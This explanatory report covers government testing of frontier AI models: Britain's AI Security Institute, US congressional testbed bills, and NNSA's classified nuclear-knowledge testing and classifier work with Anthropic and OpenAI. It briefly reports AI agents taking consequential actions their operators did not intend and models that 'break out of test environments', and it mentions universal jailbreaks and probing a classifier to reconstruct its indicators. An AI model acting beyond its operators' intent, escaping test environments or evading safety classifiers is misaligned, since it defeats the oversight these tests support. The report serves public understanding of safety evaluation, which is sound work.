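Progress over the next six months was slow, at least in public. Hogarth reported in February 2024 that the institute had started testing unreleased models, but did not name the models or the companies. The government's spring Budget mentioned a test of one frontier model before its release. The institute's first published results, in May, covered models that were already public. The institute wrote of "real engagement" from the companies and promised to share more later. Confidentiality may explain some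 of the missing detail, but the public record contained no evidence that all nine companies were keeping their promise.

Access improved later in 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart tested new models together before release. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic was keeping from the public because of its hacking abilities. One minister told the House of Lords that the institute had early access because developers respected it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

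Although the institute was respected, it was not guaranteed access to new models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By October 12 the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after "work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The mention of the US government suggests that British access to American models may now depend partly on Washington as well as on the companies.

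Britain did not turn the promises into a legal duty. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Westminster Brief recorded that Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member of Parliament, later questioned the voluntary approach. She pointed out that testing before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. This shows the limits of the institute's powers more than a fault in its tests, because the institute could not have blocked the release even if a test had predicted the problem.

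### What the institute has produced

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the institute's own account of its work, lists tests of more than 30 models, a persuasion study with over 76,000 participants published in *Science*, and software such as Inspect that other governments and companies use. It also reports that attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse found dozens of vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer harmful questions of almost any kind.

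Beaumont also reported that a project with Grey Swan, an AI security company, had found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That number probably counts successful attacks, many of which would exploit the same weakness, rather than separate flaws. Reports that developers had made changes in response to dozens of flaws would be better evidence of the institute's value. Davies told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and then report back, but outsiders have few ways to check how well the fixes work.

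For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, as it acknowledged when it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report gives selected, combined results, not a full score for each model. The institute still keeps much of its research private, and developers don't tell its researchers how they trained their top models, according to The Star. Secrecy makes sense for a test about nerve agents, but it also means the public has to take much of the institute's record on trust.

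The institute's cyber tests are the easiest to judge from outside because they had visible effects. The institute published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The government then urged company boards, in an open letter to businesses, to make cybersecurity a priority, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The institute had cautioned that testers gave the model explicit instructions and access to its targets, so the results don't show what it would do against a well-defended company without such help.

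In May 2026 the institute published test results on the longest cyber tasks that frontier models could finish reliably. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports that this length had been doubling every five months since late 2024. That is about a fivefold increase per year (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3), and most recent models were well ahead of the trend. Test tasks that challenge today's models may therefore be too easy within months.

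Narayan also told Parliament about cases that summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of them, and the institute had reported one of its own. A testing body that lets agents work for hours or days can therefore cause such accidents itself.

### Was it built from scratch?

The taskforce rejected that description in its first progress report, writing that "Leading on AI safety does not mean starting from scratch or working alone." The new parts were its team of AI researchers, its tests and its software. Its parent department supplied its administration, and the prime minister's office and a university provided its computers. Its knowledge of threats came largely from agencies that had studied them for decades. Britain also has its own nuclear weapons establishment at Aldermaston and a center for chemical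 and biological defense at Porton Down.

The United States had larger versions of most of these things. Its weapons laboratories had much bigger computers, thousands of cleared experts and, after some delay, classified systems that could run language models. Nearly all the leading developers were American. Britain's head start came from early money, a prime minister who wanted the institute, and one team responsible for the whole job. The new American center was part of NIST, which had little money and no vaults, because the vaults belonged to the Energy Department.

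A US agency could copy several of Britain's choices without new legislation. The British pay ceiling of £145,000 is unusually high for Britain, but at about $195,000 it is close to the normal ceiling on the main US federal pay scale, which was just under $200,000 in 2026. A federal agency can also open an office in San Francisco, hire specialist firms, or work with them under a CRADA, as the American center did for DualChem.

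The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies take staff on secondment from universities, state governments and many nonprofits, but not from AI companies. Federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters in which they have a financial stake, unless an exemption or waiver applies. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his shares. An American counterpart would have had to do the same or stay out of decisions about the company. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and its value was approaching $900 billion by May 2026.

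Hiring foreigners would be harder in the United States. Most federal civil service jobs are reserved for US citizens and nationals, with some exceptions, while Britain could put a young American in charge of its red team. The US rules exclude part of the staff at every leading American developer, though the effect may be smaller than it looks because many of the world's AI researchers already live in the United States and some are citizens.

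An American president could decide alone to give the head of a testing center the same direct access to power that Hogarth had, but would need Congress to appropriate the center's funds. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually count on Parliament to approve its spending plans, so Sunak could announce £100 million and expect to spend it. A center with $10 million a year could not pay for a hundred technical staff at British rates, since their salaries alone could come to almost twice its budget if all of them earned the maximum.

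## What bills in Congress ask a testbed to contain, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 members of Congress have proposed several ways to bring together the Energy Department's vaults and weapons experts and NIST's skill in measurement. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Five texts go into the most detail about testing:

- The TEST AI Act, S. 3162, which six senators introduced on October 30, 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it and sent it to the full Senate on December 17, 2024. That Congress ended 17 days later, and the bill died with it. Senators brought the act back in 2025 as S. 1633.
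- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It went to the Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025.
- The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, S. 3952, which went to the same committee in February 2026.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft dated June 2, 2026, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.
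- The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, also by Obernolte. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0.

The last of these bills got furthest in the current Congress, but not very far. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Machines and rooms

The TEST AI Act would have given NIST access to Energy Department resources it lacked. Its lead sponsor, Ben Ray Luján, represents New Mexico, home to the department's Los Alamos laboratory and most of its Sandia laboratory. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023), told the Commerce and Energy secretaries to sign a memorandum of understanding giving NIST and other agencies the access they needed to the Energy Department's "resources, personnel, and facilities". The memorandum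 also had to provide for testbeds, "including a classified testbed as necessary", mainly to prevent the use of AI to spread weapons of mass destruction.

The committee's 2024 rewrite kept the memorandum and the classified testbed but narrowed the rest. It made the testbeds a pilot program and guaranteed access to the laboratories only for NIST. It focused mainly on AI systems that federal agencies used or were considering, so a frontier model meant for the public would have been a secondary concern unless an agency also wanted it. It also dropped the annual assessments of AI misuse.

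The rewrite could have left NIST with less authority over testbeds than before, because it would have permanently repealed the AI testbed clause in NIST's existing law and replaced it with a pilot program that ended after seven years.

Senate bill S. 3952 replaces the memorandum with a joint program, which NIST and the Energy Department would have to set up within a year. The program could use computers, testbeds and experts at the national laboratories, other federal laboratories, NIST, the National Science Foundation and private companies. The bill also calls for "the establishment of and utilization of existing classified testbeds", at the national laboratories "if necessary". This most likely means that the agencies should use existing classified testbeds and may set up new ones, but the wording is unclear because "existing" also applies to the testbeds to be established.

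Another clause lets the agencies carry out the whole program through an existing program, if it is already running when the law takes effect. If the Energy Department already tests models on a classified network, it and NIST could comply with most of S. 3952 without building any new rooms. That would save money, but the law would then add little capacity.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies most of this program, with small changes. It doesn't define "testbed", and it specifies who may waive NIST's duty to pay for the laboratories' help. S. 3952 gives this power to "the Secretary" without saying which one, while the House draft gives it to the secretary of commerce, whose department would otherwise owe the money. Yet both texts also bar the Commerce Department from using the Energy Department's funds. If Commerce waived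 payment for a month of a Livermore chemist's time, the Energy Department would have to absorb the cost. Its lawyers could reasonably object, so NIST should probably expect to pay.

H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), contains less detail about facilities than any of the other bills. The June 16 text would put a center inside NIST and have it arrange "classified and unclassified evaluations". It doesn't mention testbeds or give the center a right to use the laboratories, and the center's director would only have to consult the energy secretary, among others. Since NIST has little classified space, the center would need to negotiate for rooms and machines or build its own.

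Hawley and Blumenthal avoid the borrowing problem by putting the program in the Energy Department itself. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the energy secretary 90 days to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program that offers "standardized and classified testing". The department could open an office in that time, but it almost certainly couldn't build a new classified system for a frontier model, since Livermore and Los Alamos each needed more than half a year even on existing networks. The program could start on time only by using systems like theirs. It would also have to recruit or borrow people who know how to measure AI models.

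### Access to models

S. 2938 is the only one of the five bills that would let the government demand a model. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part in the program and hand over materials on request, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its system, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The ban covers sales, public access and the open release of weights, but apparently not a company's own use of its model.

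The energy secretary would have the right to request both training data and weights, and the training data could need far more storage. A training set of 20 trillion tokens, at about four bytes of text per token, would fill about 80 terabytes, while the weights of a trillion-weight model would fill about one terabyte. The secretary could avoid storing the full training set by requesting samples.

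The three 2026 texts keep government testing voluntary. Under S. 3952, the center would assess AI systems using public information or information that companies choose to provide, and a separate program would let companies volunteer their models for testing. H.R. 9363 relies on voluntary agreements much like those the center already has. Both bills also rule out new enforcement powers. That may make companies more willing to share their models, but the center couldn't require them to provide one.

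The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to hire licensed private auditors. They would also have to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to models with cybersecurity or software engineering abilities, so that the maintainers could find and fix flaws in their code. Participation in the government's own testbed program, however, would be voluntary. The maintainers could therefore have a stronger legal claim to use a frontier model than government evaluators would.

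The bills also differ on which models they cover, which affects how many a testbed must handle. S. 3952 opens its voluntary tests to any company that sells a foundation model (a general model that can be adapted to many tasks) and to makers of AI agents and robots that use one. The Great American AI Act draft applies its transparency and audit rules to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. H.R. 9363 would leave the definition to the center's director, who would have 180 days to publish it and could update it later. Leaving it to the director seems the most sensible choice, because a fixed number soon goes out of date, but Congress would then authorize the center's budget without knowing how many models the center must test.

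### Tests, staff and laboratories

S. 3952 describes the tests in the most detail. NIST and the Energy Department would have to develop automated, reproducible tests where practicable, including versions that need a lot of computing, a moderate amount or very little. They would give priority to security risks, including AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would also have to consider models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Such models could help someone design a dangerous virus but may not answer questions in ordinary language, so tests written for chatbots may be of little use on them. The bill also requires a hackathon.

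Tests that need little computing would matter to a testbed with few secure servers, because evaluators could run them on every model and save more demanding tests for the models that score high. But these lighter tests can miss abilities that appear only when an agent works for hours, so a low score wouldn't prove that a model is safe.

S. 2938 is more specific about the attackers evaluators should imitate. Its tests would have to match or exceed the methods people are expected to use to get around a model's safeguards, and testers would need skills comparable to those of "sophisticated malicious actors". It also calls for classified assessments by independent outsiders and for blind evaluations where feasible. The classified assessments imply cleared staff both inside and outside government. H.R. 9363 is much vaguer and calls for research to measure what AI systems can do over time.

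The TEST AI Act and S. 3952 rely on the laboratories' experts for staff. H.R. 9363 would let the center hire up to 15 specialists outside the usual federal hiring and pay rules, while the Great American AI Act draft sets no limit.

None of the five texts provides laboratories for checking whether a model's advice works in practice, a gap that matters most for biology and chemistry. S. 3952 mentions automated laboratories, but for discovering new materials. It also covers voluntary standards for "human-in-the-loop testing", which could include uplift studies, but it doesn't require anyone to run one.

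The table below compares these provisions, using the 2024 rewrite of the TEST AI Act and the June 16 text of H.R. 9363.

| Part | TEST AI Act | S. 2938 | S. 3952 | Great American AI Act draft | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure computing and rooms | Energy Department's, by memorandum | In the Energy Department, no details | Energy Department's, normally for payment | Energy Department's, normally for payment | Not described |
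| Access to models | Not covered | Compulsory, including weights | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Protection of developers' secrets | Not covered | Not covered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical staff | Energy Department's | Skilled attackers, inside and outside government | Energy Department's and others' | Energy Department's, plus special hires | Up to 15 special hires |
| Laboratories for physical checks | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
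| Tests and software | Tools for attacking and defending AI systems | Testing protocols | Automated tests at three levels of computing | Automated tests at three levels of computing | Research on measurement |
| Money for testing | No sum | No sum | No sum | $100 million a year for the center, no separate sum for testbeds | $20 million a year for the center |

### The money

Congress funds most programs in two steps. It first authorizes spending, usually up to a stated amount, and then appropriates the money, which may be less than that. The sums in these bills are authorizations. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

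H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million total. Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the work in his own bill. He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the amount to $100 million a year and another to remove the limit of 15 special hires. He told the committee that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed, but that the figure should be clearer before a House floor vote. Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want the question to delay the bill.

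Even $20 million would barely pay a hundred specialists at the normal federal pay ceiling, leaving almost nothing for servers or the laboratories' time. At $100 million a year, the center would have about as much money as the British institute.

The Great American AI Act draft authorizes $100 million a year, but only for fiscal 2027 through 2029. Cybersecurity Dive reported the total of $300 million as the center's budget. The testbed program has no sum of its own, and the center would also have to use the money to license private auditors, review their findings and handle reports of safety incidents. The center could also charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend them without waiting for a new appropriation from Congress.

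The draft's time limits don't match either. The section that creates and funds the center would expire after three years, while the testbed program would run for seven. Unless Congress renewed the center, NIST and the Energy Department would have a testbed program for about four more years without the center created to do the testing.

S. 3952 sets no amount for its testbed program, but it could help produce the cost figure that Obernolte lacked. That figure would be based on actual tests, so it would come only after the program had started. The bill would require the agencies to assess how much computing their tests need and to look for ways to reduce it. Within a year, NIST would also have to tell Congress the total value of its agreements to pay the Energy Department.

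### What no bill specifies

None of the five texts specifies how much computing a testbed should have, and S. 3952 only orders the assessment. None specifies how many accredited rooms a testbed should have or whether they should be approved for Secret, Top Secret or compartmented work. Tests of nuclear knowledge also need people and systems approved for Restricted Data, a category that the testbed provisions do not mention. The provisions also set no deadline for evaluators to finish a test, although a company that plans to release a model in a month needs the results before then.

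Bills have good reason to leave most of these details out, because hardware changes faster than laws do. A statute that required a certain number of chips in 2023 would be outdated by 2026. But the details also determine the cost, and it is hard to budget for a program that could be either one borrowed server at Livermore or a new secure data center.

The lack of rules for model weights in the government's hands is harder to defend. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could demand a developer's weights, its most valuable file, yet the bill doesn't specify where officials must store them, who may copy them, when officials must erase them or who pays if someone steals them. The bills that make testing voluntary could leave these terms to contracts. A developer that must hand over its weights or stop selling its product has much less room to bargain, so a compulsory program needs such rules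 more than a voluntary one does.

The Great American AI Act draft covers weights in more detail, but its rules apply to developers, who would have to explain how they protect unreleased weights and to report unauthorized access within 15 days of discovering it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on whether security for the weights of highly capable models is good enough. That report could cover copies held by the government, but the draft doesn't require it to.

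### The proposals of autumn 2026

Obernolte's next bill shifted from government testbeds toward private auditors. Civil society groups and Democrats had attacked the Great American AI Act draft mainly because it would override state AI laws, while some Republicans thought it would slow innovation. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It centers on risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

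In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in which NIST would set standards and frontier models would go through "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups. By contrast, S. 3952, which she had cosponsored, provided for voluntary tests. The framework has no legislative text yet. According to a committee aide in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside groups might be able to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This split would reserve cleared staff and classified rooms, the hardest parts of a testbed to get, for the tests that need them.

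The SAFE AI Act departs most from the earlier bills. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

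Evaluators working inside a company would need fewer parts than a separate testbed. The weights could stay on the developer's servers, and the government wouldn't have to buy hardware for most unclassified tests. Evaluators could also see a model months before its release, or one that the company never planned to sell. But for classified tests, the company would need an accredited room and an approved system on its own site, or the weights would have to be moved to a government facility. The plan would also need many evaluators. Five in each of six companies would be 30, twice the number of special hires that H.R. 9363 allows.

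Two other bills from the same weeks rely on independent organizations to test models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the SAFE AI Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

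Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would not do so for 18 months. The British institute measured a doubling every five months in the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can finish. At that rate, the length would grow about twelvefold in 18 months (2^(18/5) ≈ 12), so a testing program designed around the models of December 2026 would be badly out of date when it began.

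This Congress also has very little time left to pass anything before it ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors must introduce them again. A testbed clause could still pass as part of a larger bill. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend, passed as part of the annual defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. In January, Democrats take control of Congress, and Cantwell will be in line to lead the committee that handled all three Senate testbed bills.

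## Testing nuclear weapons knowledge on classified systems, 2024 to 2026

The Energy Department began testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge in 2024 under presidential orders and a voluntary agreement with a developer, without needing any of these bills. NNSA, which manages the weapons laboratories and their Restricted Data, does the testing. In 2025 this work led to a program that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons and works outside classified systems.

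### Why a developer cannot run the test alone

A company can test on its own whether its model refuses to discuss bomb-making. Checking whether the model's answers are correct is much harder because the correct answers are secret. Engineers can compare an answer with public books and papers, but some of those contain mistakes that only people with access to the secret data can identify.

The company can't send the answers to the government for marking either, because an official who confirms a detail gives away a secret, and one who corrects it gives away even more. For this reason, the Energy Department tells people with clearances not to comment on the accuracy of published material about weapons. The questions are sensitive too. A list of a hundred would show which steps American experts consider difficult, and a foreign weapons program could use it to decide where to put its effort.

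A correct answer may be Restricted Data, so a company that ran a thorough test on its ordinary servers could end up storing nuclear secrets on machines the government has not approved for them.

Refusing every nuclear question would avoid these problems, but it would also turn away engineering students and doctors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it worked with NNSA because the information is sensitive.

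### The orders of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, gave the energy secretary 270 days to plan the department's "AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds". The tools had to cover at least six kinds of threat: nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. They also had to be able to assess abilities that models were likely to gain soon (Federal Register, 2023). The order provided no funding, and the department had to carry out the plan only as far as existing law and funding allowed. S. 3952 repeats the order's definition of "testbed" with small changes.

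Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. It put NIST's institute in charge of voluntary unclassified testing, except for nuclear risk, which it assigned to the Energy Department. NNSA had 120 days to seek a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, 180 days to complete its first evaluations and 270 days to send the president its first yearly assessment.

All three deadlines fell after Biden left office, between February and July 2025. The public record doesn't show whether NNSA met them.

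### The procedure

No public document describes a complete nuclear test, but the 2024 memorandum and the companies' accounts give the main steps:

1. The developer delivers the model to a classified system. The memorandum told NNSA to prepare the technical and legal means to transfer proprietary, open-weight and government models quickly and securely.
2. NNSA staff and laboratory scientists prepare the questions. The memorandum called for automated tests, which the department would update regularly, and an interface through which people could question a model live. Both could draw on Restricted Data and on classified information about threats.
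3. Testers run the model as delivered. Where appropriate, they also fine-tune or otherwise modify it to bring out more of its abilities, since someone who stole the weights could do the same.
4. People with the right clearance and a need to know read the answers. Trained reviewers decide whether anything the model wrote is classified.
5. NNSA reports the results. Under the memorandum, it had 30 days to share them with NIST's institute, as far as classification allowed, and the institute would pass serious findings and suggested fixes to the developer.

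A developer whose staff have no clearances could probably learn that its model gave too much help in some broad area, but not which question revealed the problem or which part of the answer was correct. Its engineers would then have to fix the problem without being able to examine it. They might make the model refuse all questions in that area, including those from legitimate users, and ask NNSA to repeat the test.

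The memorandum required NNSA to finish its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model "at an appropriate classification level". The 30 days did not include the time needed to install the model on a classified system. If installation took five months, NNSA could meet the deadline and still deliver its results six months after the developer had the model ready.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

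NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before the memorandum, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot program later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic supplied the models through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business and believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

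Anthropic had already released both models to the public before these tests, Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, so a dangerous finding would have come after millions of people could use the model. Claude 3 Sonnet was also only the second most capable of the three Claude 3 models, after Claude 3 Opus. The pilot showed that a company and a weapons agency could do such a test, but not that they could finish one before a release.

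Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published what the testers found. After a year of red-teaming, the two organizations decided to build a monitoring tool together, so they probably saw something worth watching for. That could have been real help with a weapon, or only conversations that looked like early attempts to get such help.

### From a secret list to a usable tool

The tool is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. Anthropic compares it to a spam filter. It has to separate potentially harmful nuclear conversations from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

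NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of indicators, or signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's staff, and this took the knowledge out of the classified system. To recognize a worrying conversation, the classifier needs information about what people ask and how they ask it, but not the correct answers, so the logs of the secret tests could stay on the classified system.

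Testing the classifier was a second problem because NNSA could not share its classified material and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

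Someone who sends a classifier thousands of slightly different prompts can work out roughly what it flags, and so reconstruct part of the list of indicators it uses. NNSA therefore had to choose indicators whose disclosure it could accept. This probably kept some of the most revealing indicators off the list, so the classifier may be weaker than one that NNSA could run on its own machines.

### How good the classifier is

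In the test with artificial prompts, the classifier labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that the classifier mistook the other 5.2% of harmful conversations for harmless ones.

These figures also imply how many of the 300 prompts were harmful. If the classifier made mistakes only on harmful prompts, its overall error rate is 0.052 times the share of prompts that were harmful. Anthropic reported an overall error rate of 0.038, so that share is about 73%. This works out to roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones, with the classifier missing 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

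Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were almost 4%, a test of that size would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. The true rate matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If 100 out of a million such conversations were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would catch about 95 harmful conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

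When Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, then identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic has not published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for real traffic.

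Heidy Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of AI companies. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

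This is a good argument against the idea that Claude could recite a secret design. It is a weaker argument against the classifier, which screens for people who seem to want a weapon, whether or not the model can help them. A model may also be able to combine public facts into something still secret. Only tests against the secret answers can show how often that happens, and those results are not public.

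Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. However, a classifier protects only services whose operator chooses to run it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without monitoring.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Anthropic's models reached NNSA through a commercial cloud company. OpenAI instead put a model on the government-owned Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. Its January 2025 agreement covered "o1 or another o-series model", according to OpenAI, so the company could install a newer o-series model without a new agreement.

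In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived with armed guards and the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Scientists were still using Venado for open research then. By late August, Venado was on a classified network, and scientists at all three weapons laboratories could question the model from their desktop computers.

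The Venado deployment showed that a leading developer will let its model weights, its most valuable file, leave its own servers if the destination is secure enough. This was uncertain before 2025, and a testbed that runs models on government machines depends on it. The deployment also showed that a machine bought for science could run a leading commercial model for many users at once.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, before the briefcases reached Los Alamos. By the time Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on the classified network, OpenAI had already released a successor, GPT-5, three weeks earlier on August 7. Each new model may need another guarded delivery and round of checks. A pre-deployment test would require delivering the model while it was still secret, when a theft would hurt the company most.

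Scientists also left little spare time on the machine. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Evaluators who wanted Venado for a month would have to compete with these users. The move to the classified network also cut off a number of open research projects.

Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the OpenAI model on its Venado supercomputer as a research tool, and nothing public indicates that Venado is a testbed for dangerous abilities. The listed uses include studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats"; the second is the closest to evaluation. Scientists can use the ordinary version of a model for help with calculations, but an evaluator also needs a version with reduced safeguards and permission to fine-tune it. Nobody has said publicly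 whether OpenAI's agreement includes either.

### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended the Energy Department's duty to plan testbeds but left the 2024 memorandum in force, so NNSA's instructions to test models lasted for another 16 months. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) dates the memorandum that replaced them to June 6, 2026.

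The new text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinds the older memorandum "and associated guidance". It is mainly about getting AI into use in the military and the intelligence agencies, and its public part contains no order to test models for nuclear knowledge. It does contain three provisions that could support such work:

- Officials had 90 days to plan the security agencies' access to advanced computing. The plan should include an "AI test range for national security use cases", if Congress provides the money.
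- The energy secretary and the heads of several security agencies had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI technology. These may include joint red-team exercises.
- Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". A dispute with one agency would therefore not have to stop another from testing the same company's models.

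The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which could again assign NNSA to test AI models' knowledge of nuclear weapons. Because the annex is classified, the public can't tell whether NNSA still has a presidential order to do this work or continues by choice.

The work continued after the 2023 order was revoked. Anthropic and NNSA announced their classifier seven months later, in August 2025. The Department of Energy's undated web page *AI* describes NNSA as the government's lead for testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. This is weak evidence that NNSA still has that role, because the wording closely follows the department's October 2024 announcement.

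The Mjölnir AI Testbed revives another part of the 2023 mandate by meeting some of its demands on infrastructure and energy security. Lawrence Livermore and the department's energy security office built the testbed, where utilities, grid operators and others can upload a model and attack it, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Users can measure how easily someone can manipulate the model or extract private data from it, and compare it with other models. A model could pass these tests and still have dangerous knowledge of nuclear warheads, because Mjölnir tests whether a model is safe to use in a power company.

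The department also kept its legal control over nuclear secrets, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act and not from either of Biden's documents.

### The Genesis Mission

The department's largest AI program since then is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* directs the energy secretary to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, AI models and scientific software into one platform. The order lists model training, simulation and AI agents that evaluate experimental results. Evaluation here means judging scientific results, not testing models for dangerous abilities.

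The department announced $320 million for the program in late 2025 and another $293 million in March 2026, but Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes that neither was new investment.

By late 2026 Genesis had added one large machine, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Lux has about 10,000 AMD chips and entered the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers in November. According to AMD, its first funded projects were due to start in October, in fields such as energy, materials, medicine and manufacturing. Oak Ridge expects a larger machine, Discovery, in 2028. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* described the lab's two systems, Equinox and Solstice, as still in early development in mid-2026. Solstice is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips.

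No public document assigns any of these machines to frontier model evaluation. NIST (2026) joined Genesis in August through its centers for manufacturing and critical infrastructure, not through the center that tests frontier models. A week after the launch, NNSA asked companies for ideas under the title "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". The 2026 memorandum directs the energy secretary to use Genesis to apply AI to national security missions. The request and the memorandum are both about using AI, although an agency that wants to use a model for weapons work also has reason to test it.

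A small share of Lux would be enough for a useful program of unclassified tests. Each of its chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four can hold a trillion-weight model, and eight leave ample room for the extra memory the model needs while answering. One percent of the machine, about 100 chips, could run 12 such models at once on eight chips each. The Energy Department could provide this by changing its priorities, without buying anything.

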